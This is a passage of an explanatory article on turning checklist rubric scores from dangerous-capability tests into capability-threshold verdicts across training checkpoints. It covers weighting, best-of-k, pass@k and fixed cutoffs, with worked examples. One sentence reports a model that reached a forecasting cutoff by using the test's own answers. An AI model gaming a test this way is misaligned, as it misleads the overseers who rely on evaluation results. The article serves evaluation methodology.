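# Converting checklist rubric scores into dangerous-capability thresholds across training checkpoints

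## Checklist rubrics, training checkpoints and capability thresholds

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, before release and often during training. Some tests are multiple-choice. Others set an open-ended task, like planning a long laboratory procedure, and the model replies with pages of text that can't be matched word for word to an answer key. A checklist rubric is one way to score such a reply. Specialists write a list of statements, called rubric items, about what a good answer contains, and a grader, either a person or a language model, marks each item as met or not met. The fractional score is the share of items met, sometimes with extra weight on the important ones, and runs from 0 to 1. Developers then treat that score as evidence of whether the model has reached a level of ability that their own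 safety policies describe as dangerous.

### A checklist at work

Take a harmless task: plan how to measure the concentration of a food dye in a soft drink, using a spectrophotometer (an instrument that measures how much light a liquid absorbs). The routine method is to measure a few solutions of known strength, draw a line through the readings, and read the drink off the line. A chemistry teacher might write five items for it, and two answers might fare like this:

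| Rubric item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Includes at least four solutions of known concentration | met | not met |
| Sets the instrument's zero with plain water | met | met |
| Names the wavelength that the dye absorbs most strongly | met | not met |
| Dilutes the drink if its reading is above the range of the known solutions | met | met |
| Multiplies the final figure back up by the dilution | not met | met |
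| Fractional score | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Answer A is the more thorough plan and earns the higher score, but it leaves out the correction for dilution. A technician who diluted the drink tenfold and then followed it would report a tenth of the true concentration. Answer B, with two known solutions and a wavelength somewhat off the dye's peak, would give a less precise but approximately correct figure. The checklist items are all sensible and the grader made no mistake, but because every item has equal weight, an omission that ruins the result lowers the score no more than one that only makes it less precise.

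Checklist scoring is common outside safety testing. *MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) presents a web-search test with 52 questions, each with its own checklist. One question asks for a report on the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes, and one of its 14 checklist items requires the report to name Adrien Brody as best actor in a drama. A language model, GPT-4.1, is given the question, answer and checklist, and marks each item yes or no with a short explanation. An answer that meets *C* of the *T* items on its checklist scores *C*/*T*. Each model under test answers every question three times because its answers can vary between runs. Average scores for the 14 models ranged from 0.26 to about 0.90.

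### Why developers split expert judgement into items

Developers also have specialists read the answers and judge how dangerous they are, but this is slow. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the work involved. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; uplift is the ability people gain from a model beyond what public tools give them.) The team, mostly at Amazon, recruited volunteers with similar levels of schooling. Those for biology had taken at least one college course in the subject but had not finished a degree. One group drew up attack plans with only a search engine, a second worked with the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Two panels of specialists, one technical and one operational,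 then graded the plans stage by stage without knowing which group had written them. The technical panel scored accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated each stage's chance of success as a percentage.

A developer might run a study like that once for an important model, but could not practically repeat it every week or two during training. A checklist is practical at that frequency because, once specialists have written the items, grading another answer takes only a few calls to a language model. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), at the research institute RAND, built an automatic grader for this reason and described it in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They had 11 language models write instructions for common laboratory techniques, and in preliminary checks the grader matched human experts who used the same rubrics.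 They also wrote that its accuracy needs more rigorous study and that it is hard to capture things like the order of steps in a rubric, which is a concern for any task that fails if the steps are done in the wrong order. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, hopes that better automated tests could flag worrying models before anyone pays for expensive assessments. Automatic rubric grading already appears in published safety results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a jury of language models that assigns rubric-based scores on one biosecurity test, with a separate model checking for refusals.

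Cost is probably the main reason to use checklists instead of overall expert ratings, but overall ratings also vary widely between experts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a report called a system card with each release. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert). Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Some of that spread may come from the scenarios, since each expert rated their own. Still, it is hard to establish a trend from such ratings. It is much easier to agree on whether a plan zeroes the instrument with plain water. Checklists still depend on expert judgement when somebody decides which statements to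 include and how much each is worth.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, which adjusts a very large set of internal numbers over weeks or months. Engineers can resume training from a checkpoint if something breaks, or test it as if it were a finished model. Developers often call the few checkpoints they test "snapshots".

Testing during training gives a developer time to prepare safeguards, or to stop, before the model is complete. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists the timing and frequency of tests among the elements these policies share and gives testing during training as one example. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" as the core of its risk assessment.

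In published practice, developers test several checkpoints per model but not every one. Anthropic writes that it generally tests multiple snapshots through training and bases its final verdict on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For an earlier model, according to a passage the commentator Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic sampled dangerous-capability transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final one, and a version without safeguards. Anthropic mostly doesn't publish the trend itself. Its biology results for Mythos 5.1 compare the model with earlier releases such as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, but give no series of scores over the training run. No developer is known to have published a full curve of rubric scores across training, so outsiders have to reason about such curves from scattered data points and statistical predictions.

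Refusals also complicate the scores. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal meets no rubric items, however much the model knows. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without that refusal training. Anthropic reports that refusals tended to lower results in its expert exercises and in its automated tests on known weapons, so several of the published scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. (The summary in the same card contradicts this by saying that all the evaluations ran on the final snapshot.) A score published under a model's name can therefore come from an earlier version that had less training and behaves differently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes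 in one entry that the final tests ran on the version the developer released, which is not always the case.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a dangerous level of ability that a developer defines in words in its safety framework. The developer usually promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

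CB-1 concerns known weapons. Under Anthropic's September 2026 card, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary ..." to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic explains that this means a well-resourced team could use the model to carry out the whole design and deployment process, for which it would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

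Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and applies the CB-1 safeguards to Mythos 5.1 as a precaution. It judges that the model does not reach CB-2. Other developers' thresholds have a similar form. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares them. OpenAI's "High" level requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats, and Google DeepMind's threshold requires uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm at severe scale.

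The wording of a threshold can also change. In April 2026, CB-2 still covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing, work toward weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report Anthropic's objection that many models already gave significant help of this kind if the text was read literally, and that this reading missed the risk the policy was about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes. The new wording changed what the test scores were evidence for, but not the scores themselves. Anterola and colleagues also note that the April policy, unlike earlier versions, does not name in advance the tests whose results would show that a model has passed a threshold, which leaves the decision to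 each system card.

### From ticked boxes to a verdict

The threshold describes what people could do with a model, while the score is the share of checklist items that a piece of text satisfies. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes ordinary benchmarks, which measure whether a model can perform a task, from dangerous-capability tests, which need to measure how that performance changes a credible route to harm.

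Expert-level output from a model does not necessarily make the people who use it more capable. Gupta and colleagues found output that qualified as expert-level instruction in all four weapon domains on one of their measures. When they compared the plans of people who had the model with the plans of people who had only public tools, they confirmed a material gain in only the radiological domain. This is about the best public evidence for the distinction, though the outcome they measured was itself a graded plan and nobody carried anything out. Anterola and colleagues also point out that existing biology tests mostly cover the stages where information is the obstacle, and that there are no agreed tests for some later stages, where the obstacles are physical skill and experience.

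For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams with general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. This bears fairly directly on CB-2, which is about replacing specialists. Anthropic reached a reassuring verdict despite this potentially worrying result, based on weaknesses that reviewers had described in words, including few novel ideas and poor strategic judgement. The company calls the automated tests necessary but not sufficient. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, discusses this dependence on human-intensive evaluations.

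This arrangement leaves readers unsure what score would reach the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged that its model fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked how high the score would have had to be to change it.

To get from ticks to a verdict, someone has to combine the items, and often repeated attempts at the same task, into one score. If the last item in the dye example counted for half the total and the other four shared the rest, answer A would drop to 0.5 and answer B would rise to 0.75. Someone also has to pick a cutoff, the score that developers treat as evidence about a capability threshold. Anthropic uses 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and when Mythos 5.1 scored above it on both, the company concluded only that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1. A crossing occurs when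 a series of scores passes a cutoff, and it is only evidence about the capability threshold.

If the grader misjudges one item on a five-item checklist with equal weights, the score changes by 0.2. Scores also vary between runs of the same model, so if a developer tests checkpoint after checkpoint and the scores hover just below a cutoff, one will eventually exceed it by chance. If scores rise and stay high, the later checkpoints may understand dilution better, but they may also have learned to write longer plans that mention everything a chemistry checklist might include.

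## Combining checklist items and repeated attempts into one score

The rule for scoring an answer from its checklist items and the rule for combining several answers to the same task can each change a model's score by more than the difference between consecutive releases.

### Fractions and weights

The plain fraction of items met, $C/T$, counts every item equally. A weighted fraction gives item $i$ a weight $w_i$. If $x_i$ is 1 when the answer meets the item and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

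$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, this is the plain fraction. In the dye example, putting half the weight on the dilution correction reversed the ranking of the two answers.

Neither formula takes anything away for a mistake. An answer could meet every item, add an instruction that ruins the result, and still score 1. Some rubrics therefore include negative items, which describe specific wrong moves and cost points when an answer makes them. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, tested 20 language models this way on the first stage of military planning. Each model read ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis and wrote a brief setting out the problem. Experts wrote 1,257 items across ten scenarios and gave each one a severity:

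| Severity | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 | leaving it out breaks the analysis |
| Important | +5 | leaving it out weakens the analysis |
| Slightly important | +2 | a useful nuance |
| Detrimental | −5 | a wrong move the staff could recover from |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | a wrong move that partial credit should not cancel |

Let $P$ be the positive items and $N$ the negative ones, and let $y_j$ be 1 if the brief makes wrong move $j$. Then

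$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i x_i - \sum_{j \in N} |w_j|\, y_j}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}$$

A perfect brief scores 1, an empty one scores 0, and a bad enough one scores below 0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues keep the negative scores because rounding them up to 0 would hide the wrong moves.

In one example, a rubric has four items weighted +9, +5, +2 and −9, where the last penalizes a mistake. A brief that meets the first two items and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. One that meets all three positive items but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44. If all four items counted equally and avoiding the mistake counted as meeting the fourth, both briefs would score 0.75.

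A nine-point deduction is large on a four-item rubric, but the real rubrics have 74 to 170 items. Based on the published item counts, the positive items in an average scenario are worth about 720 points. A critically detrimental move therefore lowers the score by little more than 0.01, and meeting one more critically important item can offset it. Such a small deduction is hard to reconcile with the label's stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 scored almost the same, 0.485 and 0.481, but GPT-6 Astra made 1.4 critically detrimental moves per brief and Kimi K3 made 2.7. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues publish these counts next to the score because the weight can understate how much one such move matters to a commander.

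The weights barely changed the ranking of the 20 models, but they lowered the scores. The top model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of items right but had a weighted score of 0.574. This difference hardly matters on a leaderboard, but it would put the model below a cutoff of 0.60 instead of above it.

### Requiring every item

Complete-answer scoring gives an answer 1 if it meets every checklist item and 0 otherwise. The average score over many tasks is the share of answers that meet every item.

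Suppose a rubric has ten items and a model meets each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of a complete answer is $p^{10}$:

| Chance of meeting each item | Expected fractional score | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 90% |

These two columns show a developer progress at different times. As the per-item success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the fractional score rises by 0.30 while complete answers remain uncommon, so complete-answer scoring would give very little early warning. From 90% to 99%, the fractional score rises by only 0.09 and would seem to level off just as the model was becoming reliable, with complete answers going from about a third to nine in ten.

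Real checklist items are not independent. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, graded models on 615 questions from business school cases, with rubrics drawn from the instructors' own solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit and gave complete answers to 49.6% of the questions. The rubrics average 13.6 items, so if items were independent, only about 19% of the answers would be complete. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in rubric length, but most of it suggests that missed items cluster, with several on a hard question and none on an easy one. Readers can't reliably work out the complete-answer rate from a published partial-credit score, so developers would need to report both.

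The choice also affects how fast models seem to improve. Patel and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, released over roughly two years, on the same questions. Partial-credit scores rose by about a third, from 63.9% to 87.2%, while the share of complete answers more than tripled, from 13.2% to 47.6%.

The gap is even wider on a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, which counts a task as done only if the work meets every criterion. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed 27.1% of the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% but completed 16.3%. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) wrote in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* that they wanted to show where agents can do "all, some, or none of a task", but a complete-answer score can't distinguish "some" from "none".

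### Which rule fits which threat

Complete-answer scoring is the better match when a single failed step ruins the plan and nobody will repair it. A plan with nine of its ten steps right is then worth no more than a plan with one step right. This scoring suits a model that acts alone, or a user who knows too little to notice a gap.

A complete-answer test fits less well when the user can fill gaps from a textbook or by asking again. Patel and colleagues describe answers with high partial scores as strong drafts that still need review, and a competent person can do a lot with a strong draft. Many rubrics also mix necessary steps with useful detail, so a model can fail a complete-answer test by leaving out a nuance. These are good reasons to keep the fractional score as well, because underestimating a model is usually the worse mistake when testing for dangerous capabilities.

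A critical-failure gate is a compromise between them. The rubric's writers choose a small set $K$ of items without which the plan would fail. An answer that misses any of them scores 0, and every other answer keeps its fraction:

$$S = \left(\prod_{i \in K} x_i\right) \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

These are the scores of the two dye answers under each rule:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
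|---|---|---|
| Plain fraction | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Half the weight on the dilution correction | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Complete answer | 0 | 0 |
| Gate on the dilution correction, equal weights | 0 | 0.6 |

The gate gives no credit to the plan that would report a tenth of the true concentration, and partial credit to the one that is only imprecise. But it also allows a single verdict to reduce the whole score to zero, so a grader's mistake on a critical item does much more harm than it would without the gate.

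Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* applies a stricter gate to Harvey's legal tasks. It requires every criterion to be met and also checks each document against the source files. A task scores 0 if the document contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest rate among the top 15 entries, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4%, averaged 0.03 material hallucinations and came first with a score of 20.8%. Checking against the source files can catch errors that the rubric writers didn't anticipate, which a list of negative items can't.

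One of Anthropic's automated biology tests has ten targets, and a model passes a target only if it meets all five criteria for it. Claude Mythos 5.1 passed one target. Anthropic puts limited trust in this result because the automatic scoring may reject some approaches that would work and accept some that wouldn't. It plans to retire the test. Requiring a model to meet every criterion doesn't help much if the criteria are poor measures of success.

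### Several attempts at one task

Almeida and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 averaged 0.815 on their web-search test in one setting, with a standard deviation of 0.022 between complete runs. Averaging over 52 questions evens out most of the variation. If the questions vary independently, the standard deviation on a single question would be about seven times as large, or 0.16. A test of one or two long tasks would even out little of this variation.

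The mean over attempts estimates what a user would get from asking once. Best-of-k is the highest score among $k$ attempts. Suppose a model's attempts at a task average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, in a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The highest of five draws from such a distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so

$$\text{expected best-of-5} \approx 0.70 + 1.16 \times 0.10 \approx 0.82$$

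If the cutoff is 0.80, the model's mean score is below it and its best-of-5 score is above it. The best score in a set of five attempts exceeds 0.80 about 58% of the time, while the average of the five exceeds it about 1% of the time. With thirty attempts, the expected best score rises to about 0.90, although the model is no more capable.

For a test with many tasks, the score also depends on whether the tester picks the best attempt at each task or the best complete run. If a test has 50 tasks like this one and is run five times, averaging the best scores on each task gives about 0.82, while taking the run with the highest average gives about 0.72.

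Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so it needs a definition of success for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If success means scoring above 0.80, the model in the example succeeds on 16% of single attempts and has a pass@5 of 58%. A tester who has run $n$ attempts, of which $c$ succeeded, can estimate pass@k as the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include a success:

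$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k also depends on how the successes are spread over tasks. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@5 of 60%, while a model with a 60% chance on every task has the same mean but a pass@5 of 99%. Both patterns seem to occur in practice. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview five attempts at each problem in a bioinformatics test. On problems that human experts could solve, the model nearly always succeeded on all five attempts or on none, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. On problems that had defeated the experts, a much larger share of the successes came from problems the model solved only once or twice in five attempts, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics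 Research*. The choice between the mean and best-of-5 would therefore matter most on the hardest problems, which are probably where a new capability would first show up.

The best attempt can also be a fluke. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AI research tasks in February 2026, the model's best run on one task scored 0.925, above the 0.9 cutoff, although its average was lower than that of earlier models. On a forecasting task, two runs beat the cutoff, but reviewers read the transcripts and found that the model had used the test's own answers in both.

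### The virology and creative biology scores

Anthropic used three of these rules in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the first long virology task, it reported best-of-5, which was 0.83 for Opus 4 and 0.55 for Sonnet 4. On the second, it reported pass@5, which was 0.72 for Opus 4 and 0.635 for Sonnet 4. It compared both with the same cutoff of 0.80, although best-of-5 and pass@5 are different kinds of quantity. By February 2026, it was reporting best-of-5 for both tasks.

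If single attempts varied as much as in the worked case, a best-of-5 score of 0.83 would correspond to a mean of about 0.71. The 0.83 must include partial credit or an average over several parts, because the best of five all-or-nothing attempts at a single task can only be 0 or 1. The card doesn't specify which, though Anthropic writes that success on these tasks "required accurate completion of all subtasks", which sounds like complete-answer scoring.

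The scores on the second task were also the highest across several snapshots, which adds another round of selection. If a developer gave three equally capable snapshots five attempts each and reported the top score, that would amount to best-of-15, or about 0.87 in the worked case.

Anthropic used the mean for a different test, "creative biology", which consists of questions about engineering harmless organisms. It treats the results as a weak indication of whether a model could help develop novel weapons. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37, and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41. When only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted, Opus 4 scored 0.81 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.74. Anthropic prefers the mean because the answers are hard to check, so an attacker with 30 answers could not verify which were correct.

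That is right for an attacker who has to choose blindly, since a random pick has an expected score of 0.45. But an attacker doesn't need to verify an answer to do better than chance. They could favour the answer that comes up most often, compare candidates with published work, ask a second model, or try something cheap in a laboratory. Suppose the attacker's ranking of the answers has a correlation $r$ with their true scores. With the same bell-shaped distribution as before, the answer they choose has an expected score of

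$$\text{mean} + r \times (\text{best-of-}k - \text{mean})$$

For Opus 4 this is 0.56 if $r$ is 0.3, and 0.63 if $r$ is 0.5. An attacker with no judgement would get the mean score, and one with perfect judgement would get the best-of-30 score. A developer could estimate $r$ fairly easily by asking biologists to pick the best of the thirty answers and then scoring their choices.

Anthropic's reason also seems to apply to the virology tasks, for which it took the best of five. Those tasks include laboratory protocols, and a novice can't tell which of five protocols would work by reading them. Taking the best of five could be defended as caution, since it makes a model look more dangerous on the virology tasks, which are evidence about a lower capability threshold. But on creative biology, which bears on the higher threshold, using the mean makes a model look less dangerous.

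The choice of scoring rule probably did little harm here. Creative biology had no clear cutoff, and Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether the new models had moved well beyond Sonnet 3.7. For that comparison, using the same rule for every model matters more than using the ideal one, and Opus 4's mean score was only 0.04 higher than Sonnet 3.7's. Anthropic reported a score of 0.603 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If that is also a mean, the score rose by about 0.15 in nine months, less than half of what Opus 4 gained from switching to best-of-30.

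## Fixed cutoffs on the score

In May 2025, Anthropic set two cutoffs for its long virology tasks. A score below 0.50 ruled the dangerous capability out, a score above 0.80 ruled it in, and a score in between meant more testing was needed. The capability was an earlier version of CB-1, and a model that had it needed stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

### Three zones

A low score can rule a capability out if the test is easier than the real activity. For example, a model that can't plan the work on paper probably can't guide a novice through it in a laboratory. Ruling a capability in from a high score requires a test that demands nearly everything the real activity does. A single written task rarely meets both conditions. Anthropic likewise describes rule-in tests as harder to run because they typically involve trials with human participants. An automated task doesn't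 fit that description well, and the 0.80 rule-in cutoff was always harder to justify than the 0.50 rule-out cutoff.

Anthropic used judgment in applying the zones. Claude Opus 4 scored in the top zone on one task and the middle zone on the other. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule the capability out, which is weaker than ruling it in, and applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks. Anthropic noted that the model was below the rule-in cutoff and released it without the extra safeguards, after weaker results in expert red-teaming and in a trial with human participants. This was a reasonable use of a middle zone, but the comparison with the rule-in cutoff was generous, because the case for releasing Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 depended on ruling the capability out and neither virology score was low enough to do so.

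### Cutoffs on success rates and averages

Anthropic used two cutoffs on a METR task in which a model writes an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. The task is graded by F1 score rather than a checklist. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged lines that are real duplicates with the share of real duplicates that the program flags. A run succeeded if it scored at least 0.80. If fewer than 20% of runs succeeded, Anthropic would rule out the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

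Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 runs (33%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%), so neither could be ruled out. But their median scores were 0.762 and 0.749, so comparing the medians with 0.80 would have led to the opposite conclusion. A low success-rate threshold makes sense for a rule-out test because a user can run the model again. The success rate is uncertain with so few runs. For example, a model that truly succeeds 20% of the time would get 8 or more successes in 29 runs about a fifth of the time. On a rule-out test, overestimating the rate only means the developer does some extra testing. Anthropic declared the task saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out.

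A two-level cutoff would also work for rubric scores. Unlike a best-of-k score, the share of successful runs doesn't tend to rise just because the tester makes more attempts.

Anthropic set a single rule-out threshold of 0.6 on the weighted average of scores from an internal suite of AI research tasks. It reasoned that a model that couldn't do most of these tasks would fall short of an entry-level researcher. A score above 0.6 would only lead to closer scrutiny. Anthropic called the boundary between weak and strong performance subjective, but it had committed to the number in advance.

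Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440 on this suite, Sonnet 4 scored 0.365 and Opus 4 scored 0.355. Anthropic was still investigating why the newer models did worse, and thought that prompts tuned for Sonnet 3.7 might explain some of the gap. If so, the choice of prompts also explains part of Opus 4's shortfall from the 0.6 cutoff. A low score rules out a capability only if the testers elicited the model's best performance.

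### From "rule-in" to "notable capability"

Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the old version it had to decide which level of safeguards each model required, so it tied its tests to yes-or-no capability thresholds. It still has to address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the new policy asks for more in the way of an overall risk assessment. In April 2026, in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced that it would put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out". The number 0.80 survived with a new meaning, which Anthropic kept in September for Claude Mythos 5.1:

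| Virology score | May 2025 | April and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | capability ruled out | no stated meaning |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | more testing needed | no stated meaning |
| Above 0.80 | capability ruled in | notable capability |

In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview saturated many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations, which left the company with more subjective evidence. Anthropic also already treated several models as having CB-1 capabilities. As MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes, Anthropic's assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. A virology score above 0.80 now mostly supports safeguards that Anthropic would apply anyway.

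The new label is probably more accurate, since a written task was never enough to show that a model has a capability. But with the old zones, outsiders knew in advance what each score would lead to, while the label "notable" doesn't commit Anthropic to anything.

Some of the newer cutoffs count serious errors or expert verdicts instead of rubric points. In one trial from the April card, biologists with doctorates spent up to 16 hours writing a laboratory protocol, which graders marked on a 96-point rubric with 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. They averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. This cutoff has a clearer meaning than a fraction of points, because any one critical failure would make the procedure fail. But for the same reason, the share of protocols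 with no critical failures matters more than the average number of failures. If the 18 failures were independent and equally likely, about 15% of protocols would have none when the average is 1.8, and fewer than 1% when it is 4.3.

Anthropic set similar cutoffs for its expert ratings of uplift, which run from 0 to 4. It would treat a median of 2 as a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, it would want at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three experts, to give a rating of 4.

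OpenAI more often bases its cutoffs on human specialists' scores. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level. Neither appears to publish a standalone cutoff, such as 0.80, for a rubric-graded biology test.

### Where the numbers come from

OpenAI did use such a number in a January 2024 study, which gave biology tasks to 50 specialists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Graders scored the answers out of 10, and OpenAI treated 8 as the cutoff for concern. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the specialists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

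The same 80% figure recurs throughout Anthropic's May 2025 card. It is the rule-in cutoff on the virology tasks and the F1 score required for a successful deduplication run. It is also one of the marks of significant risk in a trial with human participants, and the share of weapons-knowledge questions on which a model had to match experts. These scales have little in common, and scoring 80% of rubric items does not show the same level of ability as an F1 score of 0.80. The repeated figure seems to come from a habit of treating 80% as a good mark more than from four separate derivations.

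Anthropic says it based one pair of cutoffs on an analysis of the threat. In the trial with human participants, people drafted plans for acquiring a weapon with or without the model, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on a detailed rubric. Anthropic judged that a model that multiplied scores by 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. It acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real-world success but, to be conservative, used similar factors for them.

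The upper cutoff was unreachable on this scale because the group without the model averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have given a factor of only 4. Opus 4 users averaged 63%, a factor of about 2.5. That is below the lower cutoff of 2.8, but Anthropic still considered it too close to the cutoff to rule the capability out.

Outside partners helped Anthropic choose a lower and an upper bound for six computational biology tasks, but Anthropic doesn't explain how they chose them. On creative biology, it warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small gains can pass a dangerous level unnoticed if each model only has to resemble the last one. A fixed cutoff avoids this problem if someone can defend the number. Anthropic may have better arguments that it hasn't published. It withholds some cutoffs and results as too sensitive, and shares its complete assessment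 with its outside testers.

### How examination boards set pass marks

Boards that license doctors and other professionals also have to judge competence from a test score, and they have established methods for choosing the pass mark.

In the Angoff method, named after the American testing researcher William Angoff, a panel imagines a candidate who is only just good enough. Each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would get each item right. With $T$ equally weighted items, $J$ judges and estimates $p_{ij}$, the pass mark is the average of all the estimates:

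$$c = \frac{1}{TJ}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p_{ij}$$

Suppose three chemistry teachers do this for the dye checklist, imagining a technician whose measurements are barely usable:

| Rubric item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least four known solutions | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Zero set with plain water | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Correct wavelength | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
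| Dilution if the reading is too high | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Final figure multiplied back up | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Pass mark | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Answer A scores 0.8 and passes despite leaving out the dilution correction, while answer B scores 0.6 and fails. If the judges decided that a competent technician would always correct for dilution, the average for that item would rise to 1.0, but the pass mark would rise only to 0.74, and answer A would still pass. No choice of cutoff can fix this, because the checklist wrongly scores answer A above answer B.

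The method is harder to apply to a capability threshold because nobody has identified a model that only just gives novices "significant help" with a weapon, whereas chemistry teachers have met many borderline students. A panel could more easily picture the weakest plan that someone with basic training could carry out, and estimate which items it would meet.

In the contrasting-groups method, judges first sort candidates into competent and not competent using evidence other than the test score. The pass mark is the score at which the two groups' distributions cross. For a dangerous-capability test, specialists could sort written plans into workable and unworkable without seeing the scores. Suppose the two groups are the same size and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of $\mu_1 = 0.80$ for workable plans, a mean of $\mu_0 = 0.50$ for unworkable ones, and a standard deviation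 of $\sigma = 0.12$ in both groups. The distributions cross at 0.65, and a cutoff there misclassifies about 11% of each group.

That assumes both mistakes are equally bad. If one kind of mistake is $R$ times as costly as the other, the best cutoff moves to

$$c = \frac{\mu_0 + \mu_1}{2} \pm \frac{\sigma^2 \ln R}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}$$

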